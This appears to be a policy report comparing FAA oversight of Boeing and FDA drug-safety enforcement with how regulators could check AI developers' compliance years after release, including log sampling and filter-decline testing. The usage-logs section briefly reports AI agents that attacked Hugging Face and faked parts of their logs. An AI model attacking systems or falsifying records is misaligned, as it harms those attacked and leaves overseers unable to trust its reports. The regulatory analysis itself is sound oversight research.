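The FAA had identified the danger in 2007. The second condition prohibited thermal runaway, and the sixth dealt with short circuits in individual cells. But none of the battery's qualification tests drove a cell into thermal runaway to see whether the failure would spread. The condition had been legally binding for more than five years, and the FAA had formally accepted that the aircraft met it, but nobody had properly verified that it did.

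The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to design against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. Boeing's assessment neither stated nor justified its assumption that a failure would stay within one cell. The draft FAA guidance that Boeing said it was following advised companies to do both, and to allow an extra margin of safety when they couldn't fully support an important assumption.

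Several reviewers at Boeing and the FAA read the assessment without catching the problem. One reason, according to the NTSB, was that no document linked each special condition to the relevant hazards, assumptions and test results. With such a document, a reviewer who looked up the ban on thermal runaway would probably have seen that no suitable test showed compliance with it. The NTSB also found no discussion of the assumption in the available minutes of the FAA's monthly meetings with Boeing.

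Oversight of the factory was weak too. When NTSB investigators visited GS Yuasa after the fire, they saw that welding produced loose debris and that flattening the cells' internal windings left wrinkles, either of which can lead to a short circuit. GS Yuasa's scans of finished cells could not reliably detect these defects. Thales had audited the company twice without raising them. Boeing had relied on Thales and had never audited GS Yuasa itself. The FAA had not audited GS Yuasa either. Its Seattle office regarded the battery as a backup and therefore not a critical part, so the FAA's system for choosing which suppliers to evaluate did not select the company.

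There is no sign that anyone had verified the condition properly at the start and then stopped, so this was not compliance decay. Better reporting after release would not have fixed the problem, because a yearly statement that the battery complied would have repeated the same mistaken assumption until there was a fire. The same could happen with an AI developer that tests its safeguards once on an early version of a model, then reports every year that they work.

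A joint team from the FAA and Boeing reached a more favourable verdict in March 2014, finding that the 787 was "soundly designed" and that both organisations had effective ways to find and correct problems. The team was judging its own employers' work, so its praise deserves some caution. The FAA's response after the batteries failed is harder to fault.

### Grounding and redesign

On 16 January 2013, hours after the second failure, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive requiring American operators to modify the battery system, or take other FAA-approved action, before flying a 787 again. No approved fix existed yet, so the order grounded the aircraft. Only one American airline flew the 787, with six in service, but both Japanese airlines had already stopped flying theirs, and regulators in other countries followed the FAA.

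Boeing redesigned the battery to make failures less likely and to contain any that occurred. It added insulation between the cells and narrowed their operating voltage range. It also enclosed each battery in a sealed steel box, with a titanium duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The FAA approved the plan for testing the new design in March and the design itself in April. A new directive took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the first order, and required operators to install the new design.

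The NTSB notes that the special conditions had not required such a steel enclosure. Boeing had originally assumed that a failure would not spread between cells, while the new design protected the aircraft even if every cell failed. The second directive made that protection compulsory for aircraft already in service, raising the standard in a way the original conditions could not.

The FAA acted within hours, while the FDA took years to tighten the fentanyl program, but the FAA had a much easier problem. A burning battery is obvious, and the FAA knew which aircraft carried the same battery model and could ground them. Misprescribing was spread across thousands of separate decisions, and some patients badly needed the drug. Many breaches by AI developers would probably resemble misprescribing more than a battery fire.

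### Letting manufacturers check themselves

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate much of its checking. Under its Organization Designation Authorization program, a company's employees can carry out tests and inspections and make findings on the FAA's behalf, but the FAA still issues the type certificate. Boeing joined the program in August 2009, a month before it completed the safety assessment for the 787's electrical system. Individual engineers had done similar work for the FAA before then.

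The FAA has good practical reasons to delegate checks to Boeing. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any government inspector can. There is also a lot to check. The Department of Transportation's inspector general counts more than 6,800 processes in the final assembly of the 737 and 787 alone, and thousands of companies make parts for Boeing's aircraft. If FAA staff checked everything themselves, they would have less time to look for the problems most likely to cause a crash.

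The battery case is weaker evidence against delegation than it first appears, because Boeing's designated employees and the FAA's engineers both missed the faulty assumption. Taking the work away from Boeing would not have given the FAA more expertise in lithium-ion batteries. The NTSB recommended that the FAA consult a panel of independent technical experts early in the approval of new technology, which would address the lack of expertise more directly.

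A more serious objection is that the employees who approve an aircraft work for the company that wants to deliver it. FAA managers told the OIG that pressure on these employees is likely to be greatest at the final inspection, the last step before delivery. When Boeing's staff performed these inspections, the company could submit an aircraft at any time, even if the delivery schedule left too little time to examine it. FAA inspectors later required Boeing to book inspections in advance, which reduced the problem.

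The FAA has been slow to deal with complaints of such pressure. Of 34 allegations that Boeing had reported, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. It had been reviewing the other 20 for more than 454 days on average. The delays were partly because Boeing left out details the FAA needed to judge the company's own investigations, and the FAA did not make Boeing supply them. The FAA also added another layer of review, which extended its target from 30 days to 75.

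An earlier report by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX, a model that had fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. After the second crash, the FAA took back the power to issue airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787.

FAA officials began trying to return this power to Boeing in August 2023. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The OIG analysed that official's data on the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by nearly three between December 2020 and July 2023. The rise may reflect more thorough inspections rather than worse aircraft, but it hardly supports a claim of improvement. For the 787, the FAA had data from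 only three inspections. The officials did not know about the open investigations into pressure on Boeing's inspectors, and the FAA could not produce any criteria for deciding when Boeing was ready.

Senior officials had not approved the request by January 2024, when a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day and stopped Boeing from increasing 737 MAX production, according to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024). An expert panel that Congress had ordered before the accident reported in February. It made 53 recommendations on delegation and safety culture, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

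The FAA's next attempt was more careful. From September 2025, Boeing employees and FAA inspectors alternated weeks performing the final checks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports the FAA's July 2026 announcement that the two groups were making similar findings and that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

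Alternating weeks gave the FAA a direct comparison between Boeing's judgment and its own, which it had lacked in 2023. But the comparison may have made Boeing's judgment look better than it normally was, because the company's inspectors knew that the FAA was watching, and managers had strong reason not to rush them while Boeing's authority was at stake. If the FAA repeated the exercise occasionally and without notice, it could find out whether Boeing's standards had slipped.

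### Audits of the FAA's oversight

From fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the FAA carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers, though its rules required only 54. Such audits can find problems ranging from debris on a factory floor to poorly trained staff, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). But the Department of Transportation OIG concluded in October 2024 that the FAA's methods for finding and fixing production problems were not effective.

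Much of the trouble came from how inspectors chose what to audit. They tended to pick areas they already knew and rarely visited outside the weekday first shift, although some tasks took place only at other times. The FAA's database recorded which process an inspector had examined only if the inspector found a problem, so the agency could not tell which of the 6,800 assembly processes it had never checked or calculate how often its checks found something wrong.

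Inspectors also treated repeated problems as unrelated. At the 737 factory, they found 107 violations involving inspection and testing and classified only 3 as systemic. In one case, they called faulty work instructions an isolated problem even though Boeing used the same instructions on every aircraft. The FAA did not require Boeing to look for the underlying cause of violations classified as isolated.

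Even when Boeing did offer a cause, the FAA could be easy to satisfy. On at least three occasions, it accepted the explanation "program mindset institutionalized inertia in the inherited legacy build process mindset" and then approved changes to inspections that did not address the mindset.

The FAA's case-tracking system could not readily show whether a violation was a repeat, or how many extra months Boeing had received to correct it. Inspectors relied on spreadsheets, calendar reminders and their own memories. FAA guidance calls for stronger action against repeat violations, so enforcement could easily weaken when inspectors who remember earlier violations leave.

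In a first article inspection, a manufacturer checks a part from its first production run against every design requirement, fixes any faults and inspects again until a part passes. Only one of the 787's seven fuselage sections had a complete first article inspection, and it was the only section with no reported manufacturing errors. One supplier did not attempt its first inspection until it had reached its 534th section. Boeing said that inspections of the sections it made itself might have taken place, but it could not find the records. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had realised how many inspections were missing, and FAA inspectors were not required to check for them.

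Seven sections are too few to prove that the missing inspections caused the errors. But they do show that 300 audits can fail to check something as basic as whether the factory ever demonstrated that it could build the approved design. The FAA might have learned more from fewer audits that checked this first.

Boeing disclosed about 63% of the nearly 1,100 violations on record for those three years. The FAA waives fines for companies that promptly report and correct accidental violations, so this figure supports the argument that a cooperative regulator learns more. But much of what the FAA knew therefore depended on Boeing's willingness to look for problems and report them.

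Some of the weaknesses were already known in 2008, when the OIG warned that neither the FAA nor manufacturers were overseeing suppliers effectively. A joint FAA and Boeing review raised similar concerns in 2014, but ten years later FAA inspectors still did not know all the companies that made parts for Boeing. The FAA had no policy requiring it to respond formally to the findings of such joint reviews, so nobody had to decide whether to act on them.

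The FAA agreed to all 16 of the OIG's recommendations in 2024. These included setting measurable criteria for returning authority to Boeing, checking first article inspections and giving inspectors a better way to spot repeat violations. On 20 November 2026, the OIG announced a new audit of how the FAA oversees Boeing and other manufacturers, according to Varenne's *Revue de presse du 21 novembre 2026* (2026). The audit also covers suppliers and began four months after the FAA let Boeing resume certifying its own aircraft (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

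## Which penalties have drug and aviation regulators actually used?

US law allows penalties that could ruin a drug company or an aircraft manufacturer. The FDA can withdraw a drug's approval, the FAA can suspend a manufacturer's certificates, and prosecutors can seek a criminal conviction. But in the best-documented cases, companies have mostly paid sums they could afford and promised to improve. Apart from grounding aircraft, the FAA's toughest recent measure against Boeing was to limit how many 737 MAX jets it could build each month.

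### Fines for breaking a REMS

The FDA can fine a sponsor that breaks a REMS requirement, under the part of the US Code reproduced in govinfo's *Injunction proceedings*. The fine is up to $250,000 per violation, and up to $1 million for all violations decided in one proceeding. If the sponsor continues the violation after the FDA notifies it in writing, it owes $250,000 for the first 30 days, and the amount doubles for each further 30 days, up to $1 million per period. The total for one proceeding cannot exceed $10 million.

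| Days after notice | Fine for the period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| 31–60 | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| 61–90 | $1 million | $1.75 million |
| 91–120 | $1 million | $2.75 million |
| 121–330 | $1 million for each of seven periods | $9.75 million |
| 331–360 | $250,000, all that remains under the limit | $10 million |

The doubling gives a sponsor a good reason to comply within the first three months. But a sponsor that failed to comply for a year would reach the limit, and it would owe nothing more for a second year unless the FDA opened a new proceeding.

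The actual fines are somewhat higher because the government adjusts them for inflation. FDAnews' *FDA Civil Monetary Penalties Increase Across the Board* (2017) put the basic $250,000 fine at nearly $290,000 in February 2017, and later adjustments will have raised it further. The fines are still small compared with the revenue from a successful product, since a drug with $1 billion in annual sales brings in $10 million in less than four days.

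Before it can fine a sponsor, the FDA must propose the penalty in writing and offer a formal hearing. It must consider how serious the violation is, the sponsor's record and ability to pay, and, for a continuing violation, whether the sponsor is trying to fix the problem. A sponsor that loses at the hearing can go to a federal appeals court. These protections are reasonable, but they create a lot of work for the agency when it is only trying to obtain missing pharmacy figures.

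The trade publication Pharmaceutical Commerce reported that by early 2013, about five years after the REMS program began, the FDA had not fined any sponsor over a REMS or withdrawn a drug's approval for failure to carry one out. It is unclear whether the FDA has fined anyone over a REMS since. As of September 2019, it had not found a violation of either of the two opioid programs, so it had no basis for fining the manufacturers.

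In 2020, thirteen years after Congress created REMS, the HHS Office of Inspector General argued that the FDA's existing penalties were not necessarily practical for simple violations. The FDA can fine a sponsor or declare its drug "misbranded", which makes selling the drug illegal, but either step could reduce access for patients who need it. The office recommended that the FDA seek legal authority to impose fines more easily, for example when a manufacturer makes no good-faith effort to hand over data it could easily provide. The FDA said it would form a working group to explore whether such legislation was feasible.

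### Novo Nordisk and Aegerion

The Justice Department has made some REMS breaches much more expensive. In September 2017, it announced settlements with two drug companies over conduct that included such breaches.

When the FDA approved Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Victoza in 2010, it required the company to warn doctors about a possible risk of a rare thyroid cancer. A survey the following year found that half of the primary care doctors polled did not know about the risk, so the FDA told Novo Nordisk to do more. The Justice Department alleged that the company instead had its sales staff make statements that obscured the warning. About six years after the survey, Novo Nordisk agreed to pay $58.65 million.

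Novo Nordisk paid only $12.15 million of this for violating drug law. The other $46.5 million settled claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money it paid because of a company's deception. Whistleblowers can bring cases under that law and keep a share of the proceeds, and several had sued Novo Nordisk. The breach was expensive largely because public health programs had paid for the drug.

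Aegerion's drug Juxtapid lowers cholesterol in people with a rare inherited disorder, but it can damage the liver. The FDA approved it in December 2012 with a REMS intended to confine it to those patients. According to prosecutors, Aegerion used a vague definition of the disorder to sell the drug more widely and sent the FDA a misleading REMS assessment. Less than five years after approval, the company agreed to plead guilty to two misdemeanors and pay more than $35 million in total.

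Novo Nordisk's payment was roughly 0.35% of its 2017 revenue, or a little more than a day's sales. Aegerion's settlement was smaller but was a far larger share of its annual revenue, which was only in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

Both cases involved alleged deception. A sponsor that merely submits incomplete assessments, as nearly half did in the Inspector General's 2013 review, gives prosecutors much weaker grounds for a case. Similarly, in the fentanyl program, prosecutors won convictions over the Subsys bribes, but the REMS itself led to no fines.

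### Boeing's deferred penalties

In December 2015, the FAA and Boeing resolved 13 actual or potential enforcement cases in a single settlement. Boeing paid $12 million immediately and agreed to deferred penalties of up to $24 million more, which would fall due only if it broke its commitments over the next five years.

Boeing's $12 million settlement was the most an aircraft manufacturer had ever paid in an FAA enforcement case, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Boeing to pay $12M to settle U.S. jet-safety cases* (2015). In one of the cases, Boeing had missed a deadline to give airlines instructions for installing equipment that prevents fuel-tank explosions. In another, the FAA said Boeing had repeatedly submitted plans to deal with faulty fasteners, set itself deadlines and then failed to carry out the plans. The FAA did not allege that either problem had made aircraft in service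 unsafe.

The FAA's complaint was partly that Boeing had broken earlier promises, so the FAA made the new ones unusually specific. World Airline News' *Boeing’s statement on U.S. Federal Aviation Administration settlement* (2015) reprints the FAA's list. Boeing had to audit each product line at least three times a year, have its audit teams report directly to its vice president of quality, and assign each compliance problem to a named manager. The FAA also set increasingly strict targets for the quality and timeliness of Boeing's written submissions. If the FAA found a violation, Boeing had to do a second audit within 12 months to check that its fix was still working.

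The follow-up audits checked whether fixes lasted, because a company can fix a problem for an inspector and let it return a few months later. Boeing also had to send the FAA its internal audit results every quarter and a report on its overall compliance every year.

The agreement ran from January 2016 to the end of 2020, a period that included both fatal 737 MAX crashes. In February 2021, the FAA collected $5.4 million of the $24 million. An FAA lawyer told Boeing in a letter that it had not met its obligations under five of the ten pending terms, and that in some cases its "performance regressed, despite planned and implemented corrective actions and cure plans". The Day's *FAA fines Boeing $5.4 million* (2021) notes that the letter did not describe the failures in detail.

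This is unusually direct evidence of decay, since the regulator had set targets and recorded that performance on some of them got worse. The penalty also worked as designed in one respect, because the agreement barred Boeing from appealing (FAA, 2021), so the company could not delay payment for years in court.

It is harder to say whether $5.4 million was enough. Boeing missed half the pending terms but paid less than a quarter of the maximum. If the agreement set a specific sum for each target, the FAA may have collected everything it was owed. If the FAA had discretion over the amount, it was lenient with a company whose performance had declined under supervision. The FAA also announced the penalty after the agreement's five years had ended, too late to push Boeing to meet the targets.

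At least one problem covered by the agreement resembles a later failure. Boeing had promised to improve its checks that assemblies still matched the approved design after a change in design or process. Later, most of the 787's fuselage sections lacked first article inspections. These are a somewhat different check, but both are meant to show that a factory builds what the FAA approved.

The FAA used the same kind of agreement again in May 2021. The FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021) describes two main violations. Boeing had installed equipment with unapproved sensors on 759 aircraft, and had submitted about 178 aircraft for final approval with wing parts that might not have matched the design. Boeing paid $17 million and faced up to $10.1 million more if it did not complete certain corrections on time.

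The FAA (2022) explains in a settlement with Boeing that a record of violations might justify suspending a company's certificate if earlier fines have not deterred further violations. Boeing's record by 2021 plausibly met this description, but the FAA chose more fines and another set of promises. In December 2020, Congress had also allowed the FAA to impose larger penalties on manufacturers that put undue pressure on employees doing safety work on the FAA's behalf.

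### The criminal case against Boeing

On 7 January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. It alleged that two employees had misled the FAA about changes to MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. In a deferred prosecution agreement filed the same day, Boeing admitted responsibility, and the government agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing complied with its terms.

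Michigan Public (2021) reported that Boeing's agreement was worth $2.5 billion, of which the criminal fine was only $243.6 million. Another $500 million went to the families of the people who died, and about $1.7 billion went to airlines that had lost revenue while their aircraft were grounded. Boeing might have owed the airlines much of that money anyway.

Boeing also had to run an effective program to prevent and detect fraud. The three years were almost over when the panel blew out of the Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to "design, implement, and enforce" such a program, according to the chronology in the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The government could then prosecute the company on the original charge.

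The criminal case against Boeing never went to trial. In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, serve a period of probation and accept an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected that deal in December, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. In May 2025, the two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement, under which Boeing would not plead guilty and the government would ask the court to dismiss the charge.

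The U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) sets the total fine at $487.2 million but gives Boeing credit for the $243.6 million it paid in 2021. Boeing had to pay another $444.5 million to the victims' families and spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety, which could include spending since July 2024.

The rejected plea deal had required the same $455 million, and because of that deal Boeing had already charged the remaining fine to its 2024 accounts. The later deal dropped the guilty plea, the probation and the independent monitor. Instead of a monitor, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its own choosing for two years.

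O'Connor reluctantly approved the dismissal in November 2025. He found that the deal did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). But under the case law, a judge cannot stop prosecutors from dropping a case merely because he disagrees with them about the public interest. Some of the families appealed. In March 2026, the appeals court held that the government had not violated their rights as crime victims and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026). In May, it refused to rehear the case (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

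The new agreement still gives prosecutors some power over Boeing. The appeals court confirmed that they could bring the charge again if Boeing broke its promises, and they can extend the two-year term by up to a year. When the term ends, Boeing's chief executive must certify that the company met its obligations. Knowingly making a false certification is a crime, which gives the chief executive a reason to check.

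### The limit on 737 MAX production

After the Alaska Airlines accident in January 2024, the FAA capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. China Daily's *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production* (2025), a Reuters report, calls the limit unprecedented. The FAA set no expiry date for the cap, so Boeing had to satisfy the agency that it could build more aircraft safely before raising production.

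The limit stayed at 38 for 21 months. In October 2025, the FAA raised it to 42 after its inspectors reviewed Boeing's production lines, according to Yamat and Funk (2025). After consulting the FAA, Boeing announced a further increase to 47 a month in 2026. According to Air Data News, the agency had lifted the cap by then. Boeing has also been preparing a fourth 737 assembly line, and the Miami Herald reports a target of 52 a month early in 2027.

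A production limit can cost far more than a fine. If a 737 MAX sells for about $50 million after discounts, building four fewer a month delays $200 million in monthly revenue, nearly as much as either of Boeing's criminal fines. Airlines have ordered years of production in advance, so most of that revenue is delayed rather than lost. The limit also cost Boeing less than it might have, because a strike and its own manufacturing problems kept output below the permitted 38 a month for much of 2024.

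The FAA's limit on Boeing's production hurt passengers much less than a grounding would have, because airlines kept the aircraft they already had. The FAA did not have to prove a crime to impose the limit, and Boeing had to produce evidence of improvement before it could increase production. The FAA could also raise the limit gradually and inspect the factory again before each increase.

The limit works partly because no new aircraft can enter service without an airworthiness certificate. A regulator without control over each additional unit would find a similar limit much harder to enforce.

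### Available penalties and their use

| Penalty | What the law or agreement allows | How authorities have used it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA fine for breaking a REMS | Up to $10 million per proceeding, before inflation | None by early 2013; later use unclear |
| Withdrawal of a drug's approval for breaking a REMS | The drug leaves the market | None by early 2013; later use unclear |
| Justice Department case over a REMS | Fines, repayment and criminal conviction | Novo Nordisk paid $58.65 million; Aegerion agreed to plead guilty and pay over $35 million |
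| FAA fines on Boeing | Varies by violation | $12 million in 2015; $1.21 million and $17 million in 2021 |
| Deferred FAA penalties | Up to $24 million under the 2015 agreement | $5.4 million |
| Suspension of a manufacturer's certificate | Possible if fines have failed to deter | Boeing kept its certificates |
| Limit on production | No fixed amount or duration | 38 aircraft a month from January 2024, 42 from October 2025 |
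| Grounding of aircraft | Until the FAA accepts a fix | The 787 in 2013, the 737 MAX in 2019 and again in 2024 |
| Criminal conviction of Boeing | A fine of up to $487.2 million, by the government's calculation, and probation | The fine, but no conviction |

Even the larger fines are small for a company of Boeing's size. The next table compares each payment with Boeing's revenue in the previous calendar year, taken from its annual reports.

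| Payment | Amount | Previous year's revenue | Share of revenue | Time to bring in that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA settlement, December 2015 | $12 million | $90.8 billion | 0.013% | 70 minutes |
| Criminal fine, January 2021 | $243.6 million | $58.2 billion | 0.42% | 37 hours |
| Deferred penalties, February 2021 | $5.4 million | $58.2 billion | 0.009% | 49 minutes |
| FAA settlement, May 2021 | $17 million | $58.2 billion | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
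| Remaining criminal fine, 2025 | $243.6 million | $66.5 billion | 0.37% | 32 hours |

Even the full $24 million in deferred penalties would have been less than four hours of Boeing's revenue. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of turnover, which would be about $2 billion for a company of Boeing's size.

Revenue doesn't show how easily a company can pay a fine. Boeing lost nearly $12 billion in both 2020 and 2024, so its managers had reason to care about a few hundred million dollars. But those losses also show that the fines added little to what unsafe or unreliable production was already costing the company. If that cost did not produce lasting compliance, a $5.4 million penalty was unlikely to produce it.

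### Would harsher penalties hurt the public?

Regulators may hold back from severe penalties because these would hurt patients and passengers as well as the company. This is a good explanation for why the FDA rarely threatens to withdraw a drug. It imposes the strictest REMS requirements only on drugs valuable enough to keep despite serious risks, so banning one over a sponsor's poor report could leave very sick people without treatment.

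A conviction could have harmed people outside Boeing too, because the company is a major defense contractor. Michigan Public reported that a conviction would bar the company from future government contracts. Fortune (2025) was more cautious, citing experts who thought it could jeopardize Boeing's status as a contractor. The government could hardly have stopped buying from Boeing altogether, so the threat was probably weaker than it sounded.

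But concern for the public does not explain why the fines were small. Fining Novo Nordisk $10 million would not have kept any patient from getting Victoza. The Inspector General's worry about access makes more sense for a drug with few patients and low profits, whose manufacturer might stop selling it.

Aviation regulators have also disrupted travel when they saw an immediate danger, grounding the 737 MAX around the world for almost two years after the crashes. The FAA seems to find it easier to stop an aircraft that might crash tomorrow than to severely punish a company for something it did years ago. Punishing an old breach protects people only indirectly, by influencing what companies do next, while the downsides are immediate. That makes punishment easy to postpone, especially when the breach is a missed report and nobody has been hurt.

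### Is a breach too hard to prove?

The other common explanation is that regulators struggle to prove violations, and this probably does discourage REMS fines. The FDA would have to show at a hearing that a sponsor broke a specific requirement, and many requirements depend on doctors and pharmacists whom the sponsor does not control. For example, a missed training target might not be a violation.

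The Justice Department gave a similar reason for dropping the Boeing case. It argued that a jury might acquit the company, and Boeing would then face no further punishment (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A jury had already acquitted a Boeing technical pilot charged over the same software.

O'Connor called the claimed risk "unserious". In the 2021 agreement, Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession that covered every element of the charge. The pilot had argued in his defense that Boeing was making him a scapegoat for its corporate culture, an argument the company could not make for itself. Boeing had also agreed that the government alone would decide whether the company had broken the agreement, so prosecutors would not have had to prove the breach to a jury.

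This is a strong rebuttal, although no trial's outcome is completely certain and the appeals court did not rule on the point. Prosecutors had other reasons to settle. Boeing's lawyer said that more than 60 victims' families supported the deal and dozens more did not oppose it. The settlement paid those families without the delay of a trial and appeals. The Justice Department said that Boeing's compliance program had improved and that the FAA had watched the company more closely since January 2024.

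A change in the government's priorities may explain more than the burden of proof does. In 2024, prosecutors told the court that Boeing needed an independent monitor because it could not reform itself. In 2025, after a new administration took office, they agreed to let Boeing choose its own consultant, although its signed confession had not changed. This shows that the government can lose interest in strictly enforcing a company's written promises while those promises are still in place, though it doesn't prove that politics decided the case.

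The deferred penalties also fit poorly with the burden-of-proof explanation. The FAA could assess them without a trial and Boeing could not appeal, yet the agency collected only 22.5% of the maximum. Easier proof can make a penalty quicker to impose, but the regulator must still be willing to impose it, and the amount must have been set high enough to matter.

### How unused penalties affect settlements

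A penalty can influence a company even if no court imposes it. Boeing agreed to pay a larger fine and another $444.5 million to the families in a case that never reached trial. According to the appeals court, the government said it had calculated the fine from the statutory maximum it believed it could secure. If Congress had set a lower maximum, the settlement would probably have been smaller. Counting only trials and convictions therefore understates what the criminal law achieved.

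The 2015 settlement also offers some support, because Boeing accepted detailed audits and reporting duties to resolve cases that the FAA might have taken years to litigate. Novo Nordisk paid almost six times what the FDA could have fined it in one proceeding, but that was because prosecutors could use other laws with larger penalties, so the unused REMS fine does little to explain the size of that settlement.

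This influence depends on companies believing that the government might carry out its threat. In 2021, prosecutors warned Boeing that breaching its agreement would expose it to prosecution. They later found a breach, but Boeing got another agreement without a conviction. It did have to pay a substantial amount. Still, in terms of Becker's deterrence model, Boeing and other companies now have reason to think a conviction is less likely, and the next agreement has to rely on the same threat.

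## How can a regulator check an AI developer's compliance years after release?

A penalty deters a developer only if the regulator can detect the breach. By the sixth year after release, the staff, the model and the customers may all have changed, so the regulator cannot rely on what it learned at the start. It has seven main sources of evidence, which suit different kinds of obligation.

| Source of evidence | Reporting duties | Usage limits | Audit duties |
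|---|---|---|---|
| Documents on request | Whether a report exists, and its date | What the rules are, but not whether they work | Who the auditor was and what they examined |
| Usage logs | Incidents missing from the reports | Whether customers broke the limits | Very little |
| Tests through the public service | Unreported changes to the model | Whether filters block forbidden requests | Nothing |
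| Deeper access to the model | Whether published test results are accurate | How the safeguards work and whether they are on | Whether the developer really grants access |
| Victims' accounts | Incidents missing from the reports | Harm from forbidden uses | Nothing |
| Outside audits | Whether the developer's process catches incidents | Whether safeguards work in practice | Whether the developer cooperates |
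| Whistleblowers | Incidents that managers chose not to report | Limits that exist only on paper | Records that the developer kept from an auditor |

### Documents and usage logs

Documents are the easiest evidence to check, because a small team can read a developer's incident procedures, its auditor's contract and the reports it filed. The EU's AI Office began its enforcement by asking for documents. They are most useful for establishing whether something exists and when the developer produced it. They are weak evidence on usage limits, because a written rule against helping people make weapons does not show that the filter meant to enforce it still works.

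The developer also writes most of these documents itself. Drug sponsors, who also assessed themselves, often left out information that the FDA had requested. AI developers don't have a settled format for their documents. Ziosi and colleagues describe uneven use of model cards and system cards, which set out a model's intended uses and limitations. A regulator may learn more from records that employees made for their own work, such as an engineer's message on the day a filter broke, because they are harder to polish than a yearly summary.

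Usage logs record what customers asked and how the model responded. They are the best evidence of compliance with usage limits because they show real use, and they can also reveal incidents that the developer never reported. But the developer may hold only some of them. A company hosting the model might process a recruiter's requests without knowing that the recruiter uses the answers to reject job applicants, so the regulator would need the recruiter's records too.

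Logs are expensive to store and read, and they contain private information. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that monitoring individual requests affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a model's training does not. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and a conversation can identify someone even after the developer removes the name. A developer could search its own logs and send the regulator only totals, but then the developer would control the evidence again. A better compromise might be for an independent reviewer to read a random sample of the logs on the developer's premises and report the findings without disclosing the conversations.

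Stein and Dunlop mention the narrower option of monitoring only businesses that use autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. They also note that Britain's Office for National Statistics continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers. This is a useful precedent for regularly supplying data to government, though payments are much easier to anonymise than conversations.

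Privacy also limits how far back a regulator can look, because companies that protect it delete old conversations. An inquiry that opens in the sixth year after release may find no records from the second. The logs that survive may also be inaccurate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, faked parts of theirs. Logs are therefore much stronger evidence when the system they describe cannot edit them.

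### How many interactions would a regulator have to read?

Suppose that a fraction *p* of all interactions breach a usage limit, and a regulator reads *n* interactions chosen at random. The chance that it sees no breach is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that number must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*).

If one interaction in 1,000 is a breach, *n* is 2,995, or about 3,000. For rare breaches, *n* is close to 3 ÷ *p*, so breaches that are ten times rarer require reading about ten times as many interactions.

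| Breach rate | Random samples for a 95% chance of seeing one | Reading time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 100 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 100,000 hours |

A regulator could easily put in 100 hours, but 100,000 hours would take more than 50 people working full time for a year. The most serious breaches are probably nearer the bottom of the table. A service that handled 100 million requests a day and gave dangerous help in one case per million would do so 100 times a day, yet a regulator that read 3,000 random interactions would have only a 0.3% chance of seeing an example. Finding no breaches in that sample would suggest that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, which at this volume would still allow almost 100,000 breaches a day.

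The formula also assumes that readers recognise every breach. If they notice only half, the regulator needs about 6,000 samples instead of 3,000. Some breaches are invisible in a single conversation, for example when a customer spreads a forbidden project across several accounts. And if breaches happen in a system whose logs the regulator never receives, it won't find them however many samples it reads.

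Software can scan every interaction and pass the suspicious ones to a human reader. This makes rare breaches much easier to find, but only if the software can recognise them. A regulator should still read some interactions at random, partly to estimate how much the software misses.

Sampling is better suited to measuring common faults than to finding rare ones. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes treating monitoring as a series of statistical tests. The user decides in advance how large a fall in performance is acceptable, then tests whether the actual fall is larger, with a known risk of error. The proposal covers software that makes medical predictions, but not chatbots. Even in healthcare, only 9% of AI tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment, according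 to a review the paper cites.

The same approach could show whether an AI developer's safeguards have weakened. Suppose a filter blocks 98% of forbidden requests at release but 96% five years later, so twice as many get through. The regulator couldn't distinguish this change from chance by sending 100 test requests each time, but it could with 1,000. It would also have to check results for particular groups, since Dolin and colleagues warn that an overall figure can hide a decline in some of them. For example, a filter might stop working in Swahili but still work well in English.

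### Testing the service and detecting a swapped model

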